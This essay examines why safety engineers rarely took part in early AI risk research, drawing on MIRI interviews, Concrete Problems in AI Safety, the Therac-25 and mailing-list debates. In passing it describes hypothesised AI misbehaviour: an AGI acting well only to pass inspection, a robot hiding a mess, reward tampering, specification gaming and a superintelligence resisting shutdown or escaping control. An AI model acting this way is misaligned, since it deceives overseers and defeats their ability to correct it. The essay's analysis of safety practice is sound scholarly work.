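Much of this applies to superintelligence, where nearly all the uncertainty in 2014 was epistemic. Ridgway was a safety engineer who thought his profession relied too much on failure statistics and should learn to reason about systems that have none. Muehlhauser could have asked him how he would assess a machine that nobody had built. But Ridgway also described his views as unusual, at least at his own company, so another safety engineer might have been much less useful.

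### Safer machines in hospitals

Muehlhauser asked John Fox about AGI in MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*. Fox had worked on AI in medicine since the early 1970s. In the early 1990s he set up a project to design AI systems that people could trust with safety-critical decisions, and in 2000 he and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book on AI in hazardous applications.

Fox thought standard methods would probably be good enough for simple household robots and hospital "nursebots", because these robots can do so few things. He mentioned HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a design and considers what would happen if, for example, there were too much, too little or none of something. An AGI would have to deal with hazards that its designers often could not anticipate. Fox was optimistic, but he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could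 guarantee an AGI's safety, and thought such guarantees might be impossible in principle. He did not rule out that existing techniques could make an AGI safer.

He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, but came to think this was naive because commercial suppliers put customers first. He expected that AI would need regulation. As far as he could tell, most AI professionals saw safety as either irrelevant to interesting scientific questions or science fiction. He thought he and the people who worried about superintelligence could learn from each other.

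### Why MIRI chose mathematics

Staff at MIRI had read some of the literature on safety-critical software. The institute's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* (2014) cites a survey of ways to verify AI, and an Air Force paper that warned it was becoming impossible to test autonomous systems fully. It also cites a paper on safety cases by John Rushby, who later examined how safety cases for AI could go wrong.

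The post argues that AGI would bring new hazards as well as harder versions of old ones. For example, an AGI might behave well just to pass a safety inspection. Engineers who relied on experience with very different systems would probably miss some of these new hazards.

The post describes two kinds of research that people could do before anyone built an AGI. They could improve the tools for checking that a program meets its specification, or work out what the specification should be. MIRI mostly chose the second, partly because far fewer people were working on it.

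MIRI could have presented its work in terms closer to safety engineering. In MIRI's summary of a January 2014 conversation, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to the harm from badly engineered systems, which people increasingly relied on. Muehlhauser replied that he had drafted something along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited by the approach.

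### Aiming a rocket without calculus

On 31 December 2015, Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, explained MIRI's choice in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. He imagined people who had learned to fly before they understood calculus or the motion of planets, and who now wanted to land on the Moon. They would need to do three kinds of work besides building a powerful rocket:

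- *Safety engineering* would keep the crew alive, with strong materials, escape systems and life support. In AI, it includes making software easier to inspect, making it fail gracefully and warning operators of problems.
- *Target selection* would decide where to land. In AI, it means deciding what to use a powerful system for, which is partly a question for moral philosophers.
- *Alignment theory* would work out the path to the Moon. In AI, it means finding out how to direct a powerful system towards any chosen goal.

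If the crew pointed the rocket at the Moon and launched, they would miss, even if every part worked. So the theorists would begin with an easier problem, such as how fast to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round Earth with no air. An engineer whose rockets kept exploding might object that nobody fires rockets from cannons. Soares replied that people who cannot solve the cannonball problem are not ready to plot a course to the Moon.

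MIRI's own research was similarly abstract. One topic was logical uncertainty, or how to reason without having worked out everything that follows from what one knows. Soares also proposed testing progress by asking whether someone with an extremely powerful computer, internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money could program the computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible. He thought that if they could, much of the alignment problem would be solved.

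Soares called safety engineering indispensable and expected it to become part of ordinary AI development. But he wrote that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away and might not closely resemble any existing software, which "limits our ability to identify productive safety engineering approaches". He thought alignment theory, by contrast, was abstract enough to apply to many possible designs. He did not mention that such AI had no accident record.

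Soares's definition of safety engineering leaves out part of what safety engineers do. An engineer using STPA would count a rocket that works perfectly but flies off into space as a failure, and would look for faulty control that could send it there. But Soares could answer that engineers can identify a missed landing as a hazard without knowing how to calculate the right course.

Soares noted in a footnote that Yampolskiy's term "AI safety engineering" included some of what MIRI called alignment research. The phrase in a paper's title is therefore poor evidence that safety engineers wrote the paper.

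### Accidents that had mostly not happened

Steinhardt's preferred approach reached a much larger audience in June 2016, when he, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Steinhardt and Amodei had both joined a discussion of MIRI's strategy in October 2013, which Open Philanthropy recorded in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

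"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of an AI system. Its main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its goal did not include avoiding damage to vases, hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Most of these accidents had not happened, so a safety engineer would have called them hazards. The word "accident" helped distinguish these problems from other concerns about AI, such as privacy, and made it possible to discuss badly chosen goals without relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

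The group borrowed more of safety engineering's vocabulary than its methods, and mostly proposed machine learning experiments. They did acknowledge the engineers who verify systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, but said this work had not focused much on modern machine learning.

Human factors researchers took up AGI a few years later. In a paper that appeared online in 2020, Salmon and colleagues observed that hardly anyone had examined what their discipline could contribute. They considered how fifteen categories of human factors methods could help design a system like Prometheus, a fictional AGI from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that all fifteen could contribute, though some methods would need extending, and called for immediate work. Their conclusion would have been more convincing if they had found some categories useless, but the same research group later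 applied a few of the methods to imaginary AGIs such as the traffic manager MILTON.

### What 383 papers were about

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews mostly peer-reviewed research to test how closely AI safety is connected to extinction risk. People who now associate the two may assume that anyone who did not work on extinction risk took no part in AI safety.

On 1 November 2023 they finished searching two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the results with words connected to stages in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". They also followed citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Yampolskiy's 2016 timeline of AI failures.

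The search found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 from the citations. The researchers removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, or about 14%.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that confuse a classifier. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as AIs tampering with their own rewards or resisting correction, and included the papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, summarises the result as "only a very small fraction" dealing explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

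The review probably understates the amount of work on extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of that work appears. Their choice of words also matters, since machine learning researchers use "robust" constantly and many would not describe their work on noisy data as AI safety. Conversely, the rule against narrow applications could exclude a paper on certifying one surgical robot, which is the kind of paper a safety engineer might write. The review also contains little information about the period before 2016, because most of the growth in publications came afterwards.

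Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh consider AI safety a natural extension of older safety fields. They compare work on noisy data to reliability engineering, and work on controlling agents to control theory. These similarities are real, but they do not show that reliability engineers wrote the papers, because machine learning researchers can work on the same problems without any contact with reliability engineers.

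### How complete the absence was

Only a few safety specialists took part in early AI risk work. Barrett and Baum, who drew the fault tree for superintelligence in 2016, were risk analysts, and several practitioners gave interviews to MIRI. These contacts were brief, and the permanent staff came from other fields. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reports that MIRI hired from diverse backgrounds, including philosophy and computer science. Soares had studied computer science, economics and mathematics and worked as a software engineer.

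The field was also tiny. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. If 5% of the potential candidates for those jobs had been safety engineers and MIRI had chosen at random, it would still have had an 81% chance of hiring none. Around 85 people had attended MIRI's local workshops by then. At the same 5%, a group that large would have only about a 1% chance of including no safety engineers, so their absence would mean much more. But MIRI's review of the year does not list the participants' professions, and MIRI had set up the workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists.

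MIRI's records also cover only part of the early work. A safety engineer who advised FHI or argued on LessWrong under a pseudonym would not appear in them. The records support the claim that few safety engineers took part, but not that none did.

Safety specialists had long worked on software. Leveson investigated the Therac-25's overdoses decades before MIRI's interviews, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, as well as Butler and Finelli, explained why nobody could test a critical program for long enough. Some safety specialists also worked on AI. John Fox's project on trustworthy medical AI began before the Singularity Institute existed, and by 2014 NASA and the Air Force had people studying how to check software that adapts or acts by itself. These researchers already dealt with programs whose failures they could not predict from past accidents, but the programs were much less capable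 than the people who ran them.

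## Whether the missing accident record explains the absence of safety scientists

Safety scientists mostly stayed out of early AI risk work, and superintelligence had no accident record. The missing record may be the reason they stayed out, but both things could be true without one causing the other. If it is the reason, four other things should also be true:

- Safety scientists avoid other hazards that have never caused an accident.
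- They work on computer systems that have caused accidents.
- They move into AI as its accidents accumulate.
- They give the missing record as their reason for staying away.

A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same thing. If safety scientists need an accident record to work from, we would expect them to study computers that have hurt people. But we would expect the same if they chose whatever work paid, because hospitals and regulators want help after an accident.

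### Hazards that had never caused an accident

The first prediction is wrong. Rasmussen's team spent three years studying core melts at large American power plants, though none of those plants had had one. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees partly to study unauthorised missile launches, which had never happened.

Nuclear waste is a more extreme case. In 2008 the US Department of Energy applied to build a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and its scientists had to estimate how much radiation people nearby would receive over the next million years. No deep repository for spent reactor fuel had operated for even a year. The scientists relied on what they knew about the rock, the water in it and the metal containers.

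But all these people had something specific to study. They could list a reactor's pumps or drill into the mountain, whereas in 2010 nobody could say what a superintelligence would be made of. A better version of the hypothesis is therefore that safety scientists stayed away because there was no design. Engineers routinely assess new reactors that exist only on paper, which have a design but no accidents.

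The Sunshine Coast researchers also had to make up a hypothetical AGI in some detail before they could apply their methods to it. Their work fits the second version of the hypothesis, but it also shows that researchers who want to get around the obstacle can do so.

### The Therac-25

The second prediction is right. Nancy Leveson's best-known investigation was of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and several died.

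The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or make X-rays by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, it hit the patient directly. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. Part of the software missed the change, so the machine combined settings from the two modes. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same programming error, but separate circuits stopped the beam from coming on in a dangerous state. AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

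AECL had analysed the Therac-25's hazards in advance. In its 1983 fault tree, it left out programming errors, yet put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. After a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, suffered burns, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. A hospital in Ontario had reported a similar injury months earlier. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the Therac-25 as a case where overconfidence in a design led people to discount incidents.

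Leveson and Clark Turner published their investigation of the Therac-25 overdoses in 1993. But Leveson and Peter Harvey had published a way to apply fault trees to software in 1983, two years before the first overdose. The accidents probably brought more people to the subject. Leveson's career also fits explanations other than the accident record, since the Therac-25 was a real machine with a manufacturer, customers and a regulator.

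### Safety engineers turn to AI

The third prediction is partly right. Dobbe began his 2022 chapter on system safety with the new hazards of AI in public places and the fatal accidents AI had already caused. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the NTSB investigated. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the woman. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of what is happening when they aren't in control.

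But as accidents increased, companies also put AI into more products, governments began to regulate it, and funders paid for research on its safety. In January 2018, two months before the Tempe crash, the University of York began a programme on assuring autonomous systems, with money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds work on engineering safety. The programme grew out of a much older group. University of York's *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK* puts its experience of research on safety-critical systems at more than 35 years. In 1988, when few AI systems were in use, John Rushby published a report on quality and assurance for AI software.

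Many of those who moved into AI also studied systems already in use rather than superintelligence. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about "hypothetical future inventions" such as AGI, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. So even if accidents drew safety scientists into AI, they may not have led them to study superintelligence. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 might, because it raised questions about both superintelligence and systems already in use. But the outside investigators OpenAI invited to study the agents came from METR and Redwood Research, which already specialised in AI.

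### The reasons engineers give

The best test of the fourth prediction would be statements from safety engineers in 2010 about why they ignored superintelligence, but some of the most candid statements come from later, on a mailing list for system safety engineers. In *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, Chambers (2023) argued with Bertrand Ricque, a safety standards expert at the French aerospace company Safran. Ricque said he saw nobody in industry trying to use AI that keeps learning in service for safety functions. Even for AI that had finished its training, the best error rates he saw in cars were about 3 in 1,000. He suggested waiting until error rates on test data fell to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million before discussing whether they were acceptable. Chambers called this attitude "foolish in the extreme".

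Ricque wanted performance data, which comes close to the predicted reason, though he was talking about AI in products rather than superintelligence. His deeper objection concerned how engineers justify an automatic system. He said they currently either define every state that could lead to a loss and keep those states sufficiently unlikely, or keep a person in control who understands the situation and can overrule the machine. He thought AI made the first approach impossible, because any set of training examples covers only a tiny part of what the system might meet. An accident record would identify some of the dangerous states but never all of them.

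Chambers asked how anyone could analyse the hazards of a system that nobody understands and that will sometimes fail for unknown reasons. His ten years of work on computer-controlled chemical reactors gave him a partial answer. In the 1970s, one team wrote the reactor's control program, and a separate safety group wrote "abort" software that recognised dangerous states and overrode the program, usually by shutting the reactor down. Chambers suggested building a separate AI to override a misbehaving one in the same way. This requires some way to recognise danger, which engineers can partly work out in advance.

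In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, posted to the same mailing list, Ladkin (2024) points to a different obstacle, inexperience with AI. He works in functional safety, which studies whether the automatic systems meant to keep equipment safe actually do so. The field was developing standards for AI, but perhaps only one or two of the people he knew who were involved had any experience of AI when they started. Some colleagues with little background in computer science had begun to lecture on AI as experts.

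Others are unsure which harms belong to their profession. Habli and McDermid (2024) ask in the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter whether safety engineers can realistically widen their work to include the moral, social and economic harms of AI. More accident data would not settle the question, because the profession has to decide what it is responsible for.

These statements give little support to the fourth prediction, but they come from a few people who chose to write about AI. An engineer who dismissed superintelligence for lack of data would have had little reason to write about it.

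*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* is closer to a survey, because it collects the views of ten researchers. It reports little evidence that human factors was influencing the development of AGI, and that it was unclear what specialists would need to do because the discipline covers so much. But all ten already worked on AI safety, so they are the wrong people to explain why others didn't. Interviews with engineers who were active in 2005 or 2010 and took no part would be more useful. Without their testimony, any explanation of their absence is an inference, mostly from what other people wrote years later.

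### Separate circles

One rival explanation is that the two groups never met. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risk from AI, describes early ideas about superintelligence as purely speculative and dates the first formal work to the 2000s. Even people who took catastrophes seriously could find the speculation off-putting. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". He later compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. A safety engineer who first met the subject through Kurzweil might not have looked further.

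The groups also recruited and raised money separately. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about the insularity of AI safety writes that training programmes used to recruit mainly from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, because most interested people were there before ChatGPT. MIRI relied on donations, while safety engineers usually worked for industry, universities or government.

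The name "AI safety" did not help either. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch as saying that people worried about extinction used the term as a euphemism once it had become respectable. A safety engineer could therefore have seen it in a paper about robots without realising that some of its users were worried about human extinction.

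There is good evidence that the groups were separate, but it is harder to show that the separation kept safety engineers away, because people with no interest in a subject don't read its journals either. MIRI's interviews suggest that separation mattered somewhat, since several specialists in safety-critical systems were willing to talk once somebody asked them.

### Doubts about the machine

Safety engineers may also have doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence soon. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not be among the top ten existential threats, and called it a problem for the second half of the century. Some AI experts thought a machine able to think was still several breakthroughs away.

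Those people were not safety scientists, but at least one person on the system safety mailing list had similar doubts. In July 2023, several months after the release of GPT-4, this member argued that computers would always fall far short of what people can already do. Chambers replied that the question was still open. He cited a vote by 22 AI practitioners and researchers on whether the success of large language models made AGI likely. Eight said yes, 13 said no and one said maybe.

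If many experts had doubts in 2023, engineers very probably had more in 2010. This explanation also fits the nuclear examples. Nuclear plants were already running and more were coming, so Rasmussen's team studied accidents that had never happened. An engineer who thought superintelligence was impossible would have had no reason to study it, even if simpler AI systems had caused hundreds of accidents.

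### Waiting for a client

Safety engineers usually assess a system because someone asks them to, such as a manufacturer seeking approval or a regulator deciding whether to grant it. Ladkin expects technical standards, perhaps backed by law, to limit what AI may do in safety-related systems, as they already do for other digital technology. He also complains that the German standards body charges people to take part in standards work, when he would rather be paid for his expertise.

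Before 2016 no law required a safety case for AGI, and nobody was building a system that clearly needed one. Once a public body asked for help, some specialists responded. The UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, held a conference in Berkeley a year later on AI companies' plans for managing serious risks. It invited papers on adapting good practice from other industries, and Bloomfield and Rushby presented one.

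Companies can have the same effect. In 2022, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and OpenAI staff published a hazard analysis for Codex, a model that writes computer code. The Reactor Safety Study also fits this pattern, since the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it.

Even safety engineers who volunteer may find little demand for their skills. One systems safety engineer, who also campaigns about existential risk from AI, asked on an online forum why such engineers are not "in the room". The engineer had spoken to several AI organisations and always met serious scepticism that systems safety applied to AI. The organisations seemed to prefer the usual techniques of computer science.

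The engineer blames both professions. Many safety specialists refuse to recognise AI risk as a problem, and many assume that their existing methods will work on AI without much change. The engineer thinks AI safety researchers are right to reject that assumption, but that some then reject everything the specialists know.

### Whether AI needed a new science

Soares's 2015 essay shows why MIRI might not have looked for safety engineers, since he thought alignment theory could begin before anyone knew what a superintelligence would look like. Kroll and colleagues think people who worry about AI safety, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among them, often wrongly assume that AI is too unfamiliar for traditional ideas about safety to work.

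Kroll and colleagues' counterexample is *site reliability engineering*, which large technology companies use to keep complicated and constantly changing online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure to tolerate. If a service fails more often than that, its developers delay new features until it becomes more reliable. The companies keep their services running even though the software can fail in surprising ways. But the method works because a website can go down for ten minutes and come back, so engineers can learn from many small failures. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the practice differs from safety engineering because it accepts some failures.

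*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report. Dobbe thinks the field relies too heavily on technical fixes to AI models, which he finds understandable because computer scientists and software engineers dominate it. They often confuse safety with reliability, a mistake he warned against in his 2022 chapter. For example, a facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help somebody persecute a minority.

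Dobbe is not surprised that AI lacks mature safety practices, because other new technologies have often taken many decades to develop them. That would explain some of the absence of safety scientists before 2016, even if the missing accident record played no special part. He also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because he thinks engineers can judge safety only for a system in a particular setting, and a safety case also requires a particular setting. An AGI can do almost anything, so an engineer who accepted Dobbe's view would not know where to begin assessing its safety.

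### Failures and goals

The two fields may also have studied different things, with safety engineers asking how systems fail and AI risk researchers asking which goals a machine would pursue. Khlaaf makes a similar distinction. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of her 2023 paper, alignment and fine-tuning refine the requirements for a system, so people should treat them as descriptions of how it ought to function rather than as safety measures. Even if a refinery's control program did exactly what its owners wanted, a safety engineer would still ask whether it could hurt anyone and what would prevent that.

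An AI risk researcher could reply that Khlaaf's distinction works only while the safeguards are stronger than the machine. The "abort" software in Chambers's plant could shut a reactor down because the reactor did not resist. A superintelligence might resist shutdown, so its safety would depend largely on its goals.

In less extreme cases the two subjects overlap a great deal. Kroll and colleagues describe an AI model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted healthcare costs, as its developers had asked, but costs were a poor stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost less to treat than white patients with the same conditions, because of inequalities in American society, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

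The engineer who asked about the room makes the same connection from experience with autonomous vehicles and drones. Much of that work involves imagining the narrowest or most inconvenient way a machine could interpret an instruction. When a machine behaves this way, AI researchers call it *specification gaming*, and the engineer thinks the two fields mostly use different words for the same failure. If so, the difference in subject explains less of the absence of safety scientists than it seems to, though few safety engineers had experience of a machine that could deliberately resist correction.

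### How AI risk researchers answer

Some readers of Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety thought its criticism was several years out of date. They pointed out that organisations now try to recruit from outside the old communities and that researchers work at universities, companies, charities and government institutes. The UK institute had offered £15 million in grants but could fund only about half the projects it wanted to. Another reader argued that fast-moving fields need insularity and that academic research is slow and timid. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the critics that researchers spend too little time checking their assumptions.

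If the field has opened up since ChatGPT, its isolation was not inevitable, but that does not show what caused it. The critics' testimony is also weak evidence of the cause, because most of it dates from after 2022, when AI had become an industry and people were competing for influence over its regulation. An engineer who objects to talk of extinction in 2026 may think it draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Few would have had that objection in 2006, because hardly anyone was paying attention to AI risk.

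AI risk researchers also have a good answer to the complaint that they study hypothetical machines. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and tries to work out why. Early AI risk researchers did something similar when they imagined how a superintelligence might escape control. Their imagined failures were less detailed than an engineer's would be, which was a reason to ask engineers to help.

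### Several causes at once

A safety engineer had to get past several obstacles to work on superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20,000 safety specialists in 2010:

| Stage | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of the subject | 5% | 1,000 |
| Think such machines are coming | 20% | 200 |
| Think their methods would apply | 10% | 20 |
| Can find paid work on it | 10% | 2 |

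Suppose an accident record had convinced more specialists that their methods applied, raising that share from 10% to 50%. Ten people would then have worked on the subject instead of two. Because the shares multiply, a funder who raised the last share to 50% would have had the same effect, so neither obstacle is the only explanation.

An accident record could also have affected every stage. Accidents get into newspapers, convince some doubters and lead to laws that create work for engineers, as the Piper Alpha fire did. If a record of AI accidents had doubled all four shares, 16 times as many people would have worked on superintelligence (32 instead of 2). So the missing record may have kept engineers away mainly by making the other obstacles worse.

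One can separate the effects of accidents and demand by looking for cases where only one was present. Rasmussen's reactor study had a client but no core melts. The Berkeley conference, held almost two years before the Hugging Face breach, is a weaker example. Specialists in critical systems came because a public body had asked for ideas, but AI had already caused some deaths by then, and giving a paper at a conference is a much smaller commitment than changing fields.
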